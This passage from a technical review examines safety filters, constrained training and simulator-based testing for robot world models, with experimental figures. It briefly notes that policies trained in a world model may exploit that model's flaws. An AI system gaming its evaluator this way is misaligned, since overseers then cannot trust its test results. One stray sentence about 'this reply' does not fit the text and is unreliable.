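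They also ran 480 trials on a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, replaying movements that had succeeded or failed. When the movement included a sudden jerk, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few of the failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When the images were ten steps (two thirds of a second) old, the new filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best of the other three.

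This is good evidence that observed errors reveal problems that ensembles miss, but the method can respond only after a prediction has gone wrong. In the cup example, the cup moves 6 cm per step after the second push. If the last 6 cm of the table are wet, the first surprising image may show the cup already falling.

The formal guarantee is also weak. With the settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 62 steps of a 100-step episode. Even this holds only if the robot's behaviour resembles the calibration recordings, which it may not once the filter starts changing the robot's actions.

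### Preparing for bad luck

LatentSafe's value averages over the possible outcomes the model predicts, so it can miss danger that depends on chance or on something the robot can't see. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) instead trains the filter against the worst plausible outcome. A second network changes the model's predictions to make failure more likely, while the fallback policy learns to avoid failure despite these changes. Limits on the second network keep the changed predictions close to the originals and similar to the training data.

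A simulated arm had to slide one block onto another while the block's mass, friction and bounciness varied from run to run. One task policy failed in 54% of runs, both without a filter and with the ordinary latent filter. The robust filter, LUCID, reduced this to 19%. Without the limit that keeps predictions similar to the training data, LUCID was so pessimistic that the arm never completed the task, and 43% of runs still ended in failure.

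When a real robot arm served a fried egg from a spatula, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%, even though the robot couldn't tell how slippery the spatula was. But the second network can only exaggerate outcomes that the world model has learned to represent, so someone had to anticipate the problem. The 900 training recordings had labels for every frame in which the egg had fallen or flipped.

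### Hazards that the filter cannot distinguish

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tests how much worse a filter performs when the world model's encoder leaves out a hazard. In the simulation, a planner steers a ball through a maze with a block in a random position. The camera images show the block, but the encoder was trained only to predict the next latent state and the ball's actions, without safety labels.

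One test used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of a block, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter that used the world model's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, so its designers have to choose between allowing dangerous pushes and blocking safe ones.

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs, each with its threshold set to let through about 2% of all dangerous actions:

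| Latent state used by the filter | Safe actions blocked | Dangerous actions involving the block let through | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's own | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model's, trained with safety labels as well | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The first row shows that a filter can have a low overall error rate and still miss many dangerous actions of one kind. That filter let through only 2% of all dangerous actions, because most of them involved the walls, but it let through 15% of those involving the block.

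The separate encoder did much better. With this filter, the planner reached 72% of its goals, the same as without any filter, while the share of episodes that ended with the ball hitting a wall fell from 37% to 6%. The test covers only one simulated maze, but the design suits reward-free training because the world model doesn't change and can still be used for any task. A second network keeps the information that matters for safety.

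A second encoder can't recover what the camera doesn't show, such as whether the opaque bottle in Kim and colleagues' experiment held rice. Their camera-only system had to stop whenever the predicted chance of a spill reached 2%, but with a touch sensor the limit could be 24%.

### When the filter blocks what the robot needs to learn

A filter can protect a robot while it explores, but it can also stop the robot from collecting the data that would correct the model. Nakamura and colleagues trained one model of a simulated car on recordings that contained no right turns. The filter classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid a collision only by turning right. Those states weren't dangerous, but a car that avoided them would never collect the data showing this.

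The conflict is sharper with UNISafe, because it treats the disagreement that Plan2Explore seeks out as a failure. If a curious policy proposed pushing a cup in a new way, the filter would block the push because it was new. The robot would then never observe whether the push was safe, so there would be no data to correct a false alarm.

Seo and colleagues suggest that future work could use the same uncertainty as an intrinsic reward for safe exploration. One version would let the robot seek out uncertainty up to the limit, retrain the model on what it finds, and recompute the filter. The range of situations familiar to the model would grow gradually, much as ActSafe's set of safe policies does. Seo and colleagues haven't tested this, and it would fail wherever the models agreed on a wrong prediction.

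The robot could also learn about a risky kind of movement somewhere safe. The simulated car could practise right turns far from any obstacle, and an arm could learn how a cup slides on a wet surface in the middle of the table. This works only if the model can apply what it learned there to movements near obstacles or the table's edge. Cao and Bansal's filter allows more of this practice because it doesn't treat unfamiliar states as failures, but it gives less protection the first time the robot tries something.

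### Finding examples of failure without causing harm

All the filters tested on real arms learned from recorded failures. Researchers limited the damage from these failures by using sweets, rice, wooden blocks and a tomato. Such stand-ins are useful only if they move like the objects they replace, and the M&M's result shows that even a small difference can matter.

*Guardian* (2025) automatically generates examples of failures from successful demonstrations. It alters the robot's actions in 52 simulated tasks, where failures are harmless, and also builds examples from recordings of real robots, so no one has to make a real robot fail on purpose.

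Another option is to reuse past failures. *FailureGen* (Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala, 2026) takes the movement from a recorded failure, such as dropping a reel of electronic parts, and inserts it into a recording of a successful attempt. A world model then generates a video of the likely result. This method produced 75 new clips from 23 real failures. People checked the clips because the transferred movement sometimes led to a different failure or to none.

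A failure detector trained only on real recordings found 28 of 36 failures in a separate set of real videos and raised false alarms in 5 of 41 clean ones. With the generated clips added to its training data, it found 33 and raised no false alarms. Such clips could help train a margin function, which only has to recognise a failure. They are less suitable for teaching the world model how failures come about, because a world model produced them and the new data would contain its mistakes. The method also needs at least one real example of each kind of failure.

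To prevent injuries, people can label states as failures before anyone is hurt. They could label a state as failed whenever the gripper is moving within 10 cm of a hand, then record examples with a dummy hand. The filter would learn to avoid the situation that precedes an injury, without anyone getting hurt to provide the data. But the arm could then no longer hand anyone a cup unless it stopped and let the person reach for it.

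## Practising and testing dangerous situations inside the model

In an imagined rollout, a gripper can crush a hand without hurting a real person. Researchers use such rollouts to train policies to avoid accidents, and to look for dangerous behaviour in a trained policy before it runs on a robot. Both uses depend on the model predicting an accident when one would really happen.

### Learning from imagined accidents

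To learn caution in imagination, a policy needs a predicted cost as well as a predicted reward. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added one to DreamerV3. A network learns to predict the cost of each latent state from costs the agent has already incurred, and a second critic estimates the cost still to come. In one version, the actor then trains on imagined rollouts of 15 steps. The objective is essentially

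$$\max_{\pi}\, \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily the cost counts against the reward, and training raises it while the cost exceeds the budget $d$. Suppose the budget is 1. A fast route past a cup earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 3, and a slow route earns 8 at a cost of 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the fast route scores 8.5 and the slow one 7.75, leaving out the term $\lambda d$, which is the same for both. Once $\lambda$ reaches 1, the slow route scores higher, at 7.5 to the fast route's 7. Because training adjusts $\lambda$, the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty in advance, which the fixed guardrail weight in the planning example required.

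Another version of SafeDreamer searches for a plan before every action. The search ranks all the sampled plans by cost if too few of them fit the budget, and otherwise ranks the ones that fit by reward. The budget covers a whole episode, so the planner scales up the predicted cost of each short plan to match. For example, a 15-step plan with a predicted cost of 0.3 counts as 20 in an episode of 1,000 steps.

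SafeDreamer committed almost no safety violations on several tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. But it learned to predict violations from those the agent had already committed in the simulator. Practice inside a world model can reduce the number of accidents an agent needs to learn from, but the first ones must happen outside the model.

A fixed budget is also hard to choose. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, note that it must be loose enough for exploration but tight enough to make the final policy safe. Their method, SPOWL, gives its planner limits that change with the policy. It rolls out the current policy in the world model and averages the predicted rewards and costs. A plan qualifies only if its predicted reward is at least the average reward and its predicted cost is no higher than the average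 cost. If the policy's rollouts cost 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, for example, the limit is 0.4, and a plan with a cost of 0.5 fails whatever its predicted reward. Before acting, the agent also compares the plan's first action with the policy's own choice, and uses the plan only if the critics rate its action at least as good for both reward and cost.

SPOWL's world model is implicit: it has no decoder and learns its latent state by predicting later latent states, rewards and costs. Predicting costs trains the encoder to keep information about hazards. The method achieved near-zero violations on a range of simulated tasks. However, the planner's limits are relative to the policy, so while the policy is still dangerous, the planner can accept a plan that is only slightly less dangerous.

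### SafeDojo: practising around obstacles

*SafeDojo* (2026), from June 2026, applies this idea to vision-language-action models, which are large policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Its world model is a 14-billion-parameter video generator that learns to predict frames from actions. Separate networks judge success and safety, so the world model itself trains without a reward. Policy training repeats four steps:

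1. From one starting image, generate 16 imagined attempts at the task, eight movements at a time.
2. Score every imagined frame for task success.
3. Estimate the probability of hitting an obstacle at every step.
4. Make the movements in an attempt more likely if it scored well for success compared with the other 15, and less likely if it scored badly for risk.

SafeDojo raises the weight on risk whenever the average risk exceeds a budget of 0.2. It measures an attempt's risk as the average over the 16 most dangerous steps, because an average over the whole attempt would hide a short collision. If 16 of 240 steps each have a 50% chance of contact and the rest have none, the attempt's risk is 50%, while the average over all steps would be 3.3%.

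SafeDojo's risk network receives the current latent state and the next eight movements and returns eight probabilities, without looking for a collision in the generated video. With these inputs, 48% of attempts at one task succeeded without a collision. Basing the estimates on the predicted future alone reduced this to 36%. Adding the predicted future to the usual inputs raised it only to 50%, while overall task success fell slightly. SafeDojo suggests that accumulated prediction errors may have made the future states less useful.

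The policies were tested on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles, and on real Franka arms with a box in the way. "Safe success" means completing the task without touching the obstacle. The simulated results are averages over 16 tasks, and the real-arm results come from 10 trials on each of five tasks.

| Policy | Simulated success | Simulated safe success | Simulated episodes with a collision | Real success | Real safe success |
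|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 36.1% | 20% | 10% |
| AEGIS (a safety filter) | 32.4% | 28.5% | 18.5% | 18% | 16% |
| SafeVLA (trial and error with a safety constraint) | 54.3% | 45.0% | 28.8% | 40% | 36% |
| WoVR (a world model without a safety constraint) | 50.6% | 37.6% | 40.5% | 66% | 22% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 27.3% | 76% | 70% |

In simulation, SafeDojo had a higher rate of safe success than SafeVLA mostly because it finished more tasks; the two collided almost equally often. This lead disappeared when the obstacles were in places not used in training, where safe success was 49.6% for SafeDojo and 49.5% for SafeVLA, and SafeDojo collided slightly more often. The real-world results look much better, with 35 safe successes in 50 trials compared with SafeVLA's 18, but the obstacle was always a box on the direct path.

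SafeDojo needed 50 collision-free demonstrations per task on the real robot, and no real accidents. All its collision examples came from a conventional simulator, which supplied 1,500 attempts for each group of four tasks, half of them with a collision. Training one version of SafeVLA involved 4,282 unsafe attempts, compared with 750 for SafeDojo.

This is probably the best evidence so far that a policy can learn to avoid physical collisions without causing any on the real robot. However, the labels record only whether contact occurred, so brushing against a hand and crushing it get the same label. Someone also had to build a simulator in which the relevant accidents could happen, and a collision with a box is much easier to simulate than a spill of hot tea.

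### Looking for dangerous behaviour before deployment

Testing inside a world model uses a finished policy. The model generates camera images, the policy responds with movements, and the model generates the images that should follow. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) did this for a two-armed robot with four cameras, using a version of the video generator Veo 2 that they had adapted to robot data.

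They first compared eight versions of a policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. People watched the eight-second videos and marked each attempt a success or failure. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, although its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

The team then used an image editor to change the scenes, and built physical copies to check the predictions. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object to pick up would harm performance most, followed by a new background, and that extra toys on the table would matter least. The videos also helped to explain the failures. For example, when the policy was told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a banana, which was more familiar.

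The researchers looked for hazards in scenes where the danger would depend on how the policy moved. They generated a set of scenes and used a language model to filter out unsuitable ones. In one video, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still on it. When the researchers recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

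In both cases, a person watching could see the danger in the robot's movement, so the simulator didn't have to predict an injury or a cracked screen. This makes the test easier for a video model to pass, and it suggests checking the videos for risky actions as well as accidents.

The simulator also made obvious mistakes. In one video, a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else, and the simulator was generally poor at modelling contact with small objects. Eight seconds is also short for many chores, so a test could end with the cup safely in the gripper, before the robot carried it past anyone.

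### How closely predicted and real success agree

Most studies of such tests report two numbers, which *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains. The Pearson correlation measures how nearly the predicted and real success rates fall on a straight line. The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures mistakes in the ranking of $n$ policies:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\; |R_i - R_j|\, w_{ij}$$

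where $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is 1 if the model puts policies $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and 0 otherwise.

A model can score perfectly on both measures and still be misleading about safety. Suppose three policies knock the cup over in 2%, 6% and 10% of real attempts, and the model predicts 0%, 1% and 2%. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, but the model predicts no accidents for the first policy and a fifth of the real rate for the third.

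The correlations reported in 2026 are high. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 for three policies on four tasks. Its training data include failed attempts from a simulator, because false predictions of contact can inflate success rates and hide failures. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies over 540 runs, with GPT-5 judging the videos. In those runs, though, the model received the first image and each policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy didn't have to react to generated images, which it would have to do in a test before deployment.

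Yin and colleagues, whose play-trained model reached a correlation of 0.88, also compared the kinds of failure it predicted with those on the real robot and found broadly similar proportions. Knowing the kinds of failure is more useful for safety than knowing the success rate, because a policy that misses the cup can have the same success rate as one that throws it on the floor.

Predicted success is often too high for poor policies. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared predictions for four policies with results from a conventional simulator. The earlier world models sometimes showed a failed grasp as a completed task, and a straight line through their predictions was

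$$\text{predicted success} = 0.919 \times \text{actual success} + 0.087$$

By this formula, a policy that always fails has a predicted success rate of 8.7%, while one that always succeeds has 100.6%. The bias is therefore largest for the policies that fail most often, which are the ones testing most needs to identify. Training on counterfactual examples reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The two models in *Persistent Robot World Models* also made tasks too easy, but the Veo simulator made them too hard, so no single correction works for every model.

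Realistic images are a poor guide to which model to trust. *GigaWorld-1* draws on 324,000 generated clips, chained into complete attempts that people scored. A distorted video with the right outcome scored higher than a clean one with the wrong outcome. The models whose predictions kept following the robot's actions over a long attempt agreed best with real robots.

### What an imagined accident proves

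A test inside a world model can identify a dangerous policy only if the model sometimes shows the danger. *ICAT* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video generators do this, using 909 cases based on accident reports and safety guidance. Each case has a starting image and an instruction to do something risky, such as dropping frozen food into hot oil, but the instruction doesn't say what should happen next. Six video generators produced eight videos per case, and people checked whether the scene was right, whether the risky action took place, and whether the documented consequence followed.

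Veo 3.1, the strongest system, got the whole sequence right in only 13.3% of cases, even when judged on the best of the eight videos. When it showed the right scene and action, the consequence followed at about the right severity 23.5% of the time. Sora 2 scored 17.3% on that measure, and the other four systems scored 0%. In many videos, the frozen food cooked without incident.

These generators respond to written instructions, not motor commands, so the figures may not apply to a world model adapted to one robot. Some clips may also have ended before the accident. The generators can depict many of these hazards when the instruction describes the outcome, so the low scores understate what they have learned about accidents. But a tester can't describe the accident in the instruction, because the generator would then show one even if the policy were safe.

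The value of a test depends on how often the model shows an accident in a dangerous situation, $s$, and how often it wrongly shows one in a safe situation, $f$. If $p$ is the probability of danger before the test, then after a clean result it is

$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

With $p = 10\%$, Veo 3.1's 23.5% for $s$, and an invented false-alarm rate of 3%, a clean test lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to about 8%, so it gives little reassurance. An imagined accident raises the probability to about 47%, which is a good reason to investigate, although slightly more than half of such alarms would be false.

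More rollouts without failures add evidence of safety only if they create new chances for the failure to appear. If the model's training data never showed a full cup tipping, a thousand generated videos of upright cups add almost no evidence that the robot won't tip one. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) describe world models as a natural way to test for failures too hazardous to stage, but note that these models struggle to predict what they haven't seen. They consider how to generate new kinds of dangerous situation an open problem.

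The model can also predict an accident that would not happen in reality, as the object that appeared from nowhere shows. The Gemini Robotics Team recreates the scene with props, which is the right response. It takes a few careful trials, and the tester already knows what might go wrong.

### Ranking policies and certifying them

Even so, many decisions don't need an accurate accident rate. An engineer choosing between two versions of a policy only needs to know which is better. In *DreamTrue*'s formula, predicted success is too high for almost every policy, but a better policy still gets a higher prediction. Liang and colleagues make a similar point about using reward models to select from a fixed set of candidates.

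I find no fault with this reply for task performance, but ranking policies by safety takes more.

A safety test has to compare accident rates, but the correlations above compare success rates. In SafeDojo's real trials, WoVR completed 66% of its tasks and SafeVLA 40%, but WoVR touched the obstacle in most of its successful attempts. SafeVLA therefore had more safe successes, 36% compared with 22%.

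*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may also misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits the simulator's flaws. A policy trained inside a world model may exploit that model's flaws, so testing it in the same model would repeat the errors it learned from. Wang and colleagues say the value of such a test depends on how independent the evaluator is of the system it tests, and on whether the simulated conditions cover those the robot will meet.

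Certifying a policy means showing that its real accident rate is below some limit, and this takes real trials. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. They run some situations both ways and use the average difference to correct the simulator:

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i)$$

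Here $f$ is a simulated result, $y$ is a real one, $n$ is the number of paired trials and $N$ is the number of extra simulated trials. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 43 times in the simulator and 35 times on the robot. The correction is −16 percentage points, so the estimate is 74%.

The method also gives a valid margin of error, however biased the simulator is. With a conventional physics simulator, it reduced the number of real trials needed for a given precision by 20–25%, but there was no reduction when the simulator was too far from reality. A learned world model could replace the simulator, but most of the real trials would still be needed.

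Rare accidents are harder to correct for. If a policy has an accident in 1% of attempts, 50 real trials will contain none about 60% of the time, and the correction will then miss any accidents the model missed. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 real trials without an accident. For injuries, the limit would have to be far lower, and the trials themselves would be dangerous. A dummy hand could replace a person's in the paired trials at the kitchen table, but it wouldn't suddenly reach for the cup as a person might.
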